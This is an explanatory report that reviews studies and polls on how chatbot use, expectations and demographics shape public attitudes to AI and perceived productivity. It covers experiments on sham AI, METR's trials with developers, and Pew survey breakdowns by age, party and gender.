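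In a smaller experiment, using a chatbot had only a limited effect on how people felt about AI more broadly. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2023 study in which some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They came to fear the chatbot less and enjoy it more, but also took a more critical and realistic view of its abilities. They became less afraid of AI in familiar areas such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones, and their hopes for what AI could do for society didn't change.

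This result can be reconciled with the British one, because Schmidt and colleagues' smaller experiment could easily have missed differences of the size found in Britain. Those differences were 5 to 10 points, or roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). If Schmidt and colleagues' groups were equal in size, only differences of about 0.26 standard deviations or more would have been distinguishable from chance.

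How people use a chatbot also affects their opinion of AI. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Use matters* (Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski, 2025), participants spent three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT. Using it increased their acceptance of AI, and the effect was larger when they explored it with guidance and without a practical purpose. This kind of use also encouraged "solutionism", the belief that technology can solve all major problems. Most everyday use is more practical. If the result holds outside the laboratory, looking up facts or tidying an email would increase people's acceptance of AI less than exploring a chatbot for its own sake.

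### Do newer chatbots have a bigger effect?

The British experiment and Schmidt and colleagues' experiment both took place in 2023, when chatbots were far weaker than today's and many people had hardly tried one. Studies with newer models and longer use find that people continue to warm to the chatbot they are using. But most of these studies don't compare users with non-users, so they are weaker evidence about whether using a chatbot causes the change.

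Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. Before the persuasion experiment began, participants spent four weeks using the service for paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Over that period, their average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, and their rating of the experience rose from 3.75 to 3.90. Each increase is less than 4% of the scale's length. There was no comparison group that didn't use the service, so part of the change could have come from something else, such as the payments.

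*Tailored to you* (2026) also found that, over a series of chat sessions, participants in every condition came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it.

Sceptics can also become more positive about AI after using a chatbot. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) describes a study of 78 people who practised speaking a foreign language with AI. Of the 55 who completed surveys before and after, 60% were initially sceptical or unsure about AI. Three-quarters of those with full data became more positive, and the average improvement was 0.64 standard deviations, several times the effect in Britain. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and nearly a third of the learners didn't complete both surveys. Those who disliked the practice may have been more likely to drop out.

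Broader attitudes to AI change less. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* found that people's general attitudes to AI chatbots were largely unchanged after five days of friendly conversation with one. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, people had a single counselling chat, and about half were told that they were talking to an AI. Their average score for positive attitudes to AI was 3.50 before the chat and 3.48 after it. With only about 55 people in each group, the study could have been too small to detect a modest change. People's expectations can also affect how they judge a short session.

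Even a month of daily use may change people's minds only about the things they used AI for. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), about 980 people talked to AI over 28 days. Some had personal conversations, some non-personal ones, and others could talk about anything. Overall, the share who would rather discuss a personal issue with a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Among people assigned non-personal conversations, it fell by just 1.5 points.

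### Whose opinions change over the years?

The Danish study shows how opinions changed over two years of ordinary life. Among people who were unsure about AI in healthcare in 2022, 29% of the 226 who went on to use ChatGPT saw mainly benefits by 2024, compared with 14% of the 2,010 who didn't use it.

The researchers expressed such differences as odds ratios, after adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes. The odds here are the number of people who changed to a particular view divided by the number who kept their original one. An odds ratio above 1 means that ChatGPT users were more likely than others to make that change:

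| View in 2022 | View in 2024 | Odds ratio for ChatGPT users | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsure | Mainly benefits | 3.21 | 2.34–4.40 |
| Unsure | Benefits equal risks | 1.46 | 1.01–2.11 |
| Mainly benefits | Unsure | 0.32 | 0.24–0.42 |
| Benefits equal risks | Unsure | 0.47 | 0.32–0.69 |
| Mainly risks | Unsure | 0.27 | 0.08–0.98 |

In the unadjusted figures, users were about twice as likely to be won over. The odds ratio of 3.21 doesn't mean they were 3.21 times as likely.

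People who already had a view in 2022 were less likely to become unsure if they used ChatGPT, but there was no sign that using it turned critics into supporters or the reverse. Using ChatGPT may therefore mainly help people make up their minds, and not always in AI's favour. Without the weights that matched the sample to the population, unsure people who used ChatGPT were also more likely than those who didn't to end up seeing mainly risks (odds ratio 2.35).

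These people chose for themselves whether to use ChatGPT, and those who tried it despite being unsure may have been more open to persuasion. The sample was also unusual. About half had diabetes, because the original survey deliberately included many people with the disease, and the ChatGPT users averaged 61 years old. Only 13% of them used it often.

However, a year-long study of heavier users found that both good and bad opinions of AI faded. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 adults from an earlier experiment. In summer 2024, some had spent at least 10 minutes a day for five weeks talking to a chatbot about social and emotional matters, while the rest used AI as they normally would.

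In one study, average positive attitudes to AI fell from 3.90 to 3.65 on a five-point scale between August 2024 and August 2025, and negative attitudes fell from 3.54 to 3.17. Because negative attitudes fell further, the gap between the two widened slightly in AI's favour, from 0.36 to 0.48 points. People also reported becoming more dependent on AI. Perhaps they felt less strongly about it because it had become an ordinary part of their lives. The study had no group of non-users, so we can't tell whether using AI caused these changes.

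The five weeks of assigned use had no clear effect on attitudes a year later. The group that had done it scored 3.71 for positive attitudes and 3.21 for negative ones, compared with 3.55 and 3.11 in the other group. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, only a fairly large difference would have been significant.

Pew's question about excitement and concern would not detect this kind of change, because it doesn't measure how strongly people feel. People outside the United States also have mixed feelings. The Ipsos AI Monitor (2026), which covers 32 countries, found that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common, and that increasingly the same people feel both.

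### Does working for an AI "boss" change people's views?

Many people encounter AI without choosing to use it, such as when an algorithm sorts job applications. Margalit and Raviv studied this kind of experience in an experiment with more than 1,500 American workers on Mechanical Turk, published in the *British Journal of Political Science*.

In February 2023, the workers answered questions about whether algorithms should replace people in government decisions, such as where to send police patrols or who should get food stamps. A few days later they returned for a paid task. Some read that an algorithm had chosen their task, and others that a staff member had. The assignment was actually random, and workers got either a job they wanted, with a $2 bonus, or a less attractive one without it. Both jobs involved the same work, which was reading eight comments and rating how positive or negative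 they were. Some workers read comments that were mostly favourable to AI, some read mostly unfavourable ones, and others read comments about fashion.

Four to seven days after the task, the workers again answered questions about government decisions, this time for what appeared to be a different employer. Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to their answers, whether or not it had given them the job they wanted. They had certainly noticed the algorithm, since those who had one as a boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the task.

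People who had read mostly favourable comments became more supportive of using algorithms in government, including those who had been sceptical at the start. Views shifted more on using algorithms to allocate resources, such as food stamps or staff to tackle illegal construction, than on using them to decide how to punish people, and views on parole hardly changed. Support for using algorithms to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction was 12 percentage points higher among people who had read the favourable comments than among those who had read about fashion, and 8 points lower among those who had read the unfavourable ones. These effects were still present after several days, which is longer than most experiments on messages about AI can show.

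King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) takes the result to suggest that direct experience with AI has little impact on people's views about its role in government. But the experiment covered only being given work by an algorithm once, which is very different from choosing to use a chatbot every day, and only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT at the time. The comments also had an advantage because they dealt with subjects that bear directly on government decisions, such as accuracy and racial bias, while losing a $2 bonus taught a worker much less about whether an algorithm should allocate food stamps.

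### Why hasn't growing use made people less worried?

If using AI makes people like it more, concern might be expected to fall as use spreads. Instead, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2026. One reason is that the effects of use are small, and only users feel them. Suppose that using a chatbot permanently stops 10 in every 100 users from being mainly concerned, which is as large as the biggest effect in the British experiment. With 49% of adults using chatbots, that would lower concern among all adults by

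$$0.49 \times 10 = 4.9 \text{ points}$$

This estimate is generous because it assumes that the effect of half an hour's use never fades and applies equally to a different question in a different country. Even so, it is only a third of the increase. Anything that affected users and non-users alike, such as news about lost jobs, could cancel it out by making only about 5 in every 100 adults mainly concerned.

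The same thing seems to have happened in Denmark. If the unsure people who used ChatGPT had changed their minds only as often as those who didn't, about 34 fewer of them, or 0.6% of the whole sample, would have come to see mainly benefits. Over the same two years, the overall share who saw mainly benefits fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who saw mainly risks rose from 3.3% to 6.7%. Opinion worsened among users and non-users, but less among users.

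Another reason, as Schmidt and colleagues' experiment suggests, is that thinking better of a chatbot doesn't make people think better of everything called AI. Someone who finds that ChatGPT writes good emails can still worry about surveillance or their children's job prospects.

The share of users who like AI can also fall as use spreads, even if nobody changes their mind. Imagine 100 people, 20 of whom use chatbots. Ten of the users like AI, as do 16 of the 80 non-users. Then another 20 people start using chatbots, six of whom already liked AI. These newcomers like AI less than the early users did but more than the remaining non-users do, so the share who like it falls in both groups, from 50% to 40% among users and from 20% to 17% among non-users. The total who like AI stays at 26. A decline among users in separate polls is therefore weak evidence that using AI has disappointed them. To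 show that, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, as the Danish study did.

Some groups have become more negative about AI even as they adopted it. Gallup reports this among Americans under 30, 47% of whom thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 27% in 2024. Using AI may have limited that rise, but it didn't prevent it.

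## Do expectations shape how useful people judge AI to be?

People's beliefs about AI affect how useful they judge it to be, often more than they affect the results people get. Someone who thinks an AI is helping may feel they did better even when there was no AI. Hearing that a chatbot has good motives can make it seem more effective. A picture can also lose some of its appeal when people learn that AI made it. All these influences can affect polls about whether AI helps, because polls record people's judgements without checking them. For example, 61% of chatbot users told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, but Pew didn't measure their productivity.

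### Help from an AI that wasn't there

Medical researchers compare new drugs with placebos, such as sugar pills, because patients often feel better just from expecting to. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) looked for a similar effect with AI. They gave people recruited on Prolific 45 seconds to unscramble each word. They told some participants that a system would adjust the difficulty to suit them, but no such system existed.

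The first experiment compared three groups, with 255 people in total. The first group expected no help. The second heard that the difficulty would depend on their mistakes. They had higher expectations of their performance than the first group, and later rated it higher too. The third heard a more impressive story, that an AI would read their heart rate and emotions through their webcam, but their expectations and later ratings weren't significantly higher than the first group's. Each group solved between 68% and 71% of the puzzles.

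In the second experiment, the webcam story worked much better. Each of 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. On a seven-point scale, they rated their performance about 1.4 points higher with the AI, averaged across ratings made before and after the puzzles. Ratings with and without the AI fell by similar amounts once people had tried the puzzles, so the gap remained. People solved almost the same number of puzzles in both rounds, and the Bayes factor of 7.7 favours no effect. Doing both rounds may have made the contrast more noticeable and helped participants guess what the researchers hoped to find.

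Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, used a simpler task in a laboratory. A letter flashed on the screen for a twentieth of a second, and people had to say which of two letters it was. The 64 participants wore electrodes and heard that an AI would adapt the pace to their stress. They did half the trials with this AI supposedly switched on and half with it switched off. The table compares the scores people estimated with the scores they got, converting the published percentages into numbers of correct answers:

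| Experiment | Estimated, with "AI" | Estimated, without | Actual, with "AI" | Actual, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kosch and colleagues (40 puzzles) | 24.4 | 21.1 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Kloft and colleagues (200 letters) | 142 | 130 | 180 | 179 |

In the puzzle experiment, people predicted their performance with the AI almost exactly but underestimated how well they would do without it. The letter task was easier than people expected, so they underestimated their scores in both conditions, but by more when they thought they were working without AI. Someone who credits AI with a good result may therefore be underestimating what they could have done alone, even if they are right about the result.

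People in the letter experiment performed slightly better with the AI "on". They were 7 milliseconds faster and 0.7 percentage points more accurate, which Kloft and colleagues attribute to the participants' expectations. That explanation is doubtful. The analysis accounted for some people being faster than others, but not for the AI story affecting people differently, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The advantage also didn't depend on whether people later said they had believed in the AI, though it should have if belief was the cause.

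### Can a warning remove the optimism?

About half of the participants in the letter experiment read that the AI was unreliable and risky, and that it had worsened people's performance and increased their stress. The others read that it was reliable and had improved performance. Even those who read the negative description were, on average, slightly optimistic about how they would do with the AI.

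Kloft and colleagues conclude that high expectations of AI survive negative descriptions, but their results suggest a weaker conclusion. People who had read the negative description were about 0.5 points less positive than the others on the seven-point scale for overall performance. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the plausible range ran from a full point lower to almost no difference. With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

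In an online follow-up, all 90 participants read the warning, but only half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Those without that requirement expected to get 20 more letters right with the AI than without it. Those with it expected to get only about 3 more right, a difference not distinguishable from zero. They still expected to be faster with the AI, though by less than the other group. Careless reading may therefore explain part of the apparent resistance to bad news.

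The laboratory results also depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether the AI "made the task easier", people who had read the positive description gave an average agreement score of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.4 among those who had read the warning. The averages were much closer, at 4.2 and 4.0, when people were asked whether it had "improved my performance". A pollster could reasonably use either phrase to ask whether AI helps.

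### What people hear about a chatbot's motives

When people use a working chatbot, their beliefs about it can also change the conversation itself. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) studied chatbots for mental health support in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. Zewe's MIT News article, *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, reports that the researchers told users the chatbot was empathetic, neutral or manipulative. Users' beliefs about its motives affected how they interacted with it and how trustworthy, empathetic and effective they found it.

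A higher rating for effectiveness isn't evidence that the chatbot did more for anyone's mental health, but it may reflect a real difference between conversations. A person who expects manipulation may reveal little and get bland advice, while someone who expects sympathy may explain the problem properly and get a better answer.

Hou and colleagues found that describing AI in general as human-like barely changes people's opinions of its effect on society. The descriptions in the mental health study may have mattered more because they were about the specific chatbot people were going to talk to.

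Prior attitudes could affect how readily people accept such a description. Pataranutaporn and colleagues measured these attitudes by asking participants how far they agreed with statements such as "AI can help people feel happier". Someone who already agrees strongly might accept a flattering description without much thought, and someone who disagrees might look for signs that it is false. To separate the effect of the description from the effect of prior attitudes, researchers have to compare people with similar attitudes who read different descriptions.

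### Does an AI label make a picture worse?

When AI makes something instead of helping someone, believing that AI was involved can lower people's ratings of the result. Kloft and colleagues cite an experiment by Ragot and colleagues in which people rated AI-generated pictures less favourably when they were labelled as AI-made than when they were labelled as human-made. This is better evidence of a penalty than Pew's question about paintings, because people rated actual pictures instead of predicting their reactions.

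The art result and the sham-AI results may seem to conflict because people want different things in the two situations. Someone solving a puzzle wants the answer and so welcomes help, but people looking at a painting may also care about the skill and intention of the person who made it. An AI label leads them to believe there was no such person. If this explanation is right, the label should lower people's opinion of a weather forecast or a set of instructions less than their opinion of a painting or a love letter.

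It would be natural for people who dislike AI to penalise it more, but low ratings from them wouldn't prove it. They might also be harsher critics of human work. Researchers would have to measure attitudes first, assign the labels at random, and calculate the penalty separately for each group:

$$\text{penalty} = \text{average rating with human label} - \text{average rating with AI label}$$

Suppose people who like AI rate a picture 6.0 when it is labeled human-made and 5.8 when it is labeled AI-made, while people who dislike AI rate it 5.5 and 4.3. The AI label lowers the rating by 0.2 points in the first group and 1.2 in the second, so the penalty differs by one point. Studies of this difference have to be large, because even with equal-sized groups, detecting it takes four times as many participants as detecting an overall penalty of the same size. A small study that finds no link between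 prior attitude and the penalty is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

### Do people like AI more when they know less about it?

Knowledge can also affect what people expect of AI. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are typically more receptive to it. They drew on data comparing countries and on six other studies. In four surveys, the researchers had found that people expected the opposite.

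Tully and colleagues found that the link could not be explained by differences in how capable or ethical people thought AI was, or in how much they feared its effect on humanity. They propose that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works, and that these people feel awe when it does something that seems to require human qualities. AI might inspire awe by writing a poem, for example, but probably not by sorting a spreadsheet. As this account predicts, the link was weaker for tasks that people didn't think required human qualities.

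This result and the finding that heavy users of AI are more positive about it than non-users can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Someone can use ChatGPT every day without understanding how it produces an answer, or understand it well and rarely use it. People can also be receptive to AI for a task without thinking it will be good for the country.

It is less certain that learning about AI would make a particular person less receptive. People who know more about AI differ from others in many ways, and statistical controls can't account for all of them. A direct test would be to teach a randomly chosen group how AI works and see whether they became less willing to use it. Tully and colleagues think that efforts to demystify AI could reduce its appeal, and they suggest that companies aim more of their marketing at people with low AI literacy. That might increase sales,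 but people who find a chatbot magical may be less inclined to check its answers.

### Felt and measured gains in software

The best-known comparison of perceived and measured productivity gains from AI comes from software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools in early 2025.

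The researchers defined the effect of AI as

$$\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI not allowed}} - 1$$

Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had reduced the time by 20%, but tasks had actually taken 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a reduction of 39% and machine-learning researchers one of 38%.

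The size of the slowdown is uncertain because there were so few developers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving.

The developers recorded the task times themselves, so the measured result also rests on self-reports, but reporting a time is much easier than judging how much AI helped. A developer can see from the clock that a bug took 50 minutes to fix, but has to guess how long it would have taken without AI, because nobody fixed the same bug both with and without it.

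Expectations may explain the mistake, since the developers' final estimate was close to their original forecast. But the trial didn't vary what people expected, so it can't show that expectations caused the mistake. Working with AI might also feel faster because it takes less effort or because people spend less time staring at a blank screen.

### What has METR found since?

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time (confidence interval 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) believes AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers these figures an unreliable guide to the size of the speedup.

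The main problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the developer's time. If the developer submits only the tasks on which it makes no difference, the experiment will show no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

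METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer for speed was three times as fast, while the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. A researcher who uses AI to build a data dashboard in one day instead of three has worked three times as fast, but has gained little if the dashboard isn't important.

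METR suspects that even the value figures are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. People with more experience of AI tools gave higher estimates, so using the tools and knowing the research on them seem to have opposite effects. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded and many other participants came through its staff's professional networks.

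The latest experiment avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains AI models, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. There was no group without AI, so the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps. But such a large gap between two models from the same year is a good reason not to apply the 2025 slowdown to today's tools.

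### Would the public make the same mistake?

The developers' error shows that even skilled people can misjudge whether AI saves them time, but not that most of the public is wrong to say it does. The developers were working on large projects they knew extremely well, with strict standards for new code, so AI could add little to what they knew and could slow them down in many ways. Becker and colleagues stress that their result doesn't mean AI is useless elsewhere. They cite experiments with simpler programming tasks in which AI made people 21% and 56% faster, and other research in which less experienced workers gained the most. A person using AI to write an unfamiliar kind of letter is more like those less experienced workers than like the developers.

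On the other hand, most people have less information to judge their gains by than the developers did. They don't forecast how long a letter will take, time themselves and compare the result with similar letters they wrote without AI. So even if the public's real gains are larger than the developers', its estimates could be just as unreliable.

The developers' error of about 40 points was in the amount of time saved, while Pew's 61% for productivity is a share of people, so one can't be subtracted from the other. How many of Pew's respondents are wrong depends on how close their real gains are to zero. The doubtful cases are probably among the users who say chatbots help "a little", since a modest misjudgement could make a small loss seem like a small gain. Those who say "a lot" are more likely to be right that chatbots help at all.

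### What does it mean to say that AI "helps"?

A person can answer yes because AI made a task faster, easier or more pleasant, or because it improved the result. AI can provide some of these benefits without the others, and people can misjudge them, as the developers did who felt faster but weren't. For some benefits, the feeling is what matters. If someone says that talking to a chatbot makes them happier, there is no equivalent of a timed task to check that against, and the happiness is real even if it comes partly from expecting to feel better.

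AI may also help an individual worker more than it helps the employer. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output. With AI agents, code took longer to review and more of it needed revision. People at the same firm could therefore truthfully say that AI helps or that it has made more work for reviewers.

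More specific questions would reduce the guesswork. A survey could ask people about the last task they used AI for, how long it took, whether they had to correct the result and whether they used it, rather than asking whether AI makes them more productive. They could answer these questions from memory, without having to imagine life without AI. A split ballot could then ask a random half of the sample the general question before the specific ones and the other half after them. If fewer people said that AI helps after recalling a real task, expectations probably partly shape the usual answers.

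## Which groups within a country are more positive about AI?

In the United States, men, people with high incomes and Asian Americans are more positive about AI than most other people. Republicans used to worry about it more than Democrats, but by 2026 Democrats had become the more pessimistic party. Opinion has changed most among adults under 30. They use AI more than older people and were once less worried about it, but are now the age group most likely to expect it to harm society.

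The table breaks down the answers to Pew Research Center's February 2026 questions about chatbot use and AI's impact over the next 20 years. It leaves out people who expected equal amounts of good and bad or weren't sure:

| Group | Use chatbots | Positive for society | Negative for society | Positive for them | Negative for them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 14% | 48% | 20% | 37% |
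| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 17% | 39% | 26% | 30% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 18% | 38% | 24% | 28% |
| Ages 65+ | 23% | 15% | 35% | 17% | 28% |
| Men | 50% | 22% | 36% | 29% | 27% |
| Women | 47% | 11% | 43% | 17% | 33% |
| Republicans | 49% | 19% | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Democrats | 50% | 14% | 43% | 21% | 33% |
| Lower income | 41% | 14% | 40% | 17% | 32% |
| Middle income | 49% | 16% | 42% | 22% | 32% |
| Upper income | 66% | 23% | 33% | 34% | 24% |
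| Asian adults | 70% | 30% | 24% | 41% | 20% |

The margin of error is a little over 2 percentage points for men, women and each party, but 4.3 for adults under 30 and 5.6 for Asian adults.

People who use AI are generally more positive about it than people who don't, but this doesn't hold for every group. Adults under 30 and upper-income adults use chatbots at the same rate, and almost equal shares have heard or read a lot about AI (61% and 60%). Yet young adults are 15 points more likely than upper-income adults to expect harm to society. About their own lives, upper-income adults lean positive by 10 points and young adults lean negative by 17. Use and familiarity can't explain this contrast, but what people stand to lose might. Pew's upper tier starts at a family income of about $155,600 for a household of three, and people with that much money are probably better protected from a bad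 job market than people looking for their first job.

### Why did young adults turn against AI?

Young people used to be more enthusiastic about AI than older people. In surveys from 2017 to 2021, people who said they were familiar and comfortable with AI were more likely to be young, male, educated, urban and well paid, according to a review of earlier research in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022). Young people tend to take up new technologies first, and before chatbots few of them had much reason to see AI as competition.

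McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, break down by age the answers to Pew's yearly question about AI in daily life. These are the shares of each group who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
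| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern among all adults has hardly changed since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. These two groups are similar in size, so the changes nearly cancel out in the overall figure.

The margin of error for adults under 30 in the 2026 survey was probably about 5 points, so the rise since 2025 is only slightly larger than chance could produce, but the 16-point rise since 2024 is much larger. Gallup's surveys, which ask about harm and good instead, show a similar change among people under 30 since 2024.

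Pew's under-30 group doesn't contain the same people every year. Those aged 18 to 22 in 2026 were too young for the 2021 survey, and they make up about five-twelfths of the group. Suppose that the older members had kept the group's 2021 level of concern, 31%. To bring the whole group to 55%, the share of newcomers who were mainly concerned would have to be

$$31 + 24 \times \frac{12}{5} \approx 89\%$$

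That is implausibly high, so many young adults have probably changed their minds.

Expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs probably matters more to young adults, who have four decades of work ahead of them, than to people close to retirement. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected job losses rose from 61% to 73%, the largest increase in any age group. People aged 50 to 64 were about as likely to expect job losses (72%, up from 69%), but they became less concerned about AI over the same period.

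Young adults have also become more negative about AI in medicine, and fear for their own careers doesn't easily explain this. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that 45% of adults under 30 think using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments will worsen patients' health, up from 29% in 2022. Among people 65 and older, the share who expect it to improve patients' health rose by 8 points to 42%. The overall figures again barely changed. Perhaps young adults have developed a general distrust of AI that affects their answers about particular uses.

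Young adults also have more experience with chatbots, and not all of it seems to have been good. About 25% of all adults under 30 told Pew Research Center that chatbots help their creativity, and 20% said chatbots hurt it. In every older group, people who reported help outnumbered those who reported harm by a clearer margin. The age groups gave similar answers about productivity and relationships.

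### Are young adults the most negative age group?

Whether younger or older adults are more positive about AI depends on the question. People 65 and older are the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, at 59%, and only 4% of them are mainly excited, compared with 11% of adults under 30. But when Pew Research Center asked about AI's impact on society, 48% of adults under 30 expected it to be negative, compared with 37% of those 50 and older.

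One reason is that older people are more often unsure. In the February survey, 29% of those 65 and older said they didn't know how AI would affect them personally, compared with 12% of adults under 30. Leaving out the unsure, the shares expecting a negative effect on themselves are

$$\frac{37}{100-12} = 42\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{28}{100-29} = 39\%$$

for the youngest and oldest groups. A 9-point gap shrinks to 3. On society, the same calculation reduces the gap from 13 points to 8, so young adults still look more pessimistic there.

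The question also covers the next 20 years. A 75-year-old may reasonably doubt that AI will have much time to affect them but still be uneasy about it. Pew's question about concern doesn't specify a time period.

Older adults also have less experience with AI tools. Only 20% of people 65 and older use chatbots to search for information, compared with about half of adults under 50. Just 6% of the 65-and-older group feel very or extremely confident using chatbots. People in their 30s and 40s have nearly caught up with the youngest group in overall use.

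### How did the parties trade places?

In Pew's surveys from 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the gap had closed. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were mainly concerned, counting independents with the party they lean towards. Concern among Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 before reaching 51%, while concern among Republicans had fallen 9 points since 2023.

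In February 2026, Democrats were 6 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm society. That September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a much wider gap, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI "very serious". The 18-point increase may partly reflect differences between the surveys. YouGov asked how serious the risks are rather than whether harm will outweigh benefit. It also counted independents separately, which could widen the gap because people who only lean towards a party tend to hold its typical views less strongly.

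Confidence in regulation changed at the same time. The table shows the shares who told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly:

| | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US government | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

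Republicans gained confidence in the government and Democrats lost it, as one would expect after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys. Republicans went from being 16 points more doubtful than Democrats to 13 points less doubtful.

Party loyalty also seems to affect which government people trust to regulate AI. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to do it effectively, according to Pew Research Center, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union. A Democrat who says she has no confidence in AI regulation may therefore favour regulation but oppose the people currently responsible for it.

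The change of president might explain the shift in opinion of AI itself. In May 2026, The Washington Times (2026) linked the growing gap to the new administration's support for AI, and cited an Axios Harris poll in which 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. (Those are surprisingly high shares for a year in which most polls found opinion worsening. People may not remember well what they used to think.)

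But the timing only partly supports a partisan explanation. Concern among Democrats rose 20 points between 2021 and 2025, and 15 of those points came by 2023, while a Democrat was president. Chatbots arrived in those years and concern rose in every age group, so that part of the rise probably had little to do with party. The later fall in concern among Republicans is more likely to be a partisan effect.

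People on the left were not always relaxed about AI either. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues cite surveys from 2017 and 2018 in which political liberals were more likely than others to believe that AI would deepen inequality and reduce employment. Pew's 2021 question about excitement and concern may not have measured these worries, or liberals may have been less worried for a while.

The parties use chatbots at almost the same rate, so differences in overall use can't explain why Democrats are now more negative.

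### Is the gender gap closing?

Men and women still differ in their attitudes toward AI, although the gap in overall chatbot use has closed. In 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to say they had used a chatbot. In 2026 the difference was 3 points, which could be due to chance. Pew Research Center changed the question's wording in 2026, which would have narrowed the gap if more men than women had tried a chatbot once and given up. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because men who use chatbots do so more often than women who use them.

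Men are still more likely than women to use chatbots every day (27% compared with 20%). They use ChatGPT at the same rate as women but are more likely to use Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Claude. Men are somewhat more likely to use chatbots for work, news and entertainment, and women slightly more likely to use them for emotional support.

Women are also less likely than men to say that chatbots help their productivity (25% compared with 35%). Among chatbot users, about 53% of women and 70% of men say so, so the gap isn't just due to more women being non-users. Women may benefit less because they use chatbots less often or for different tasks, or they may rate the same benefit lower.

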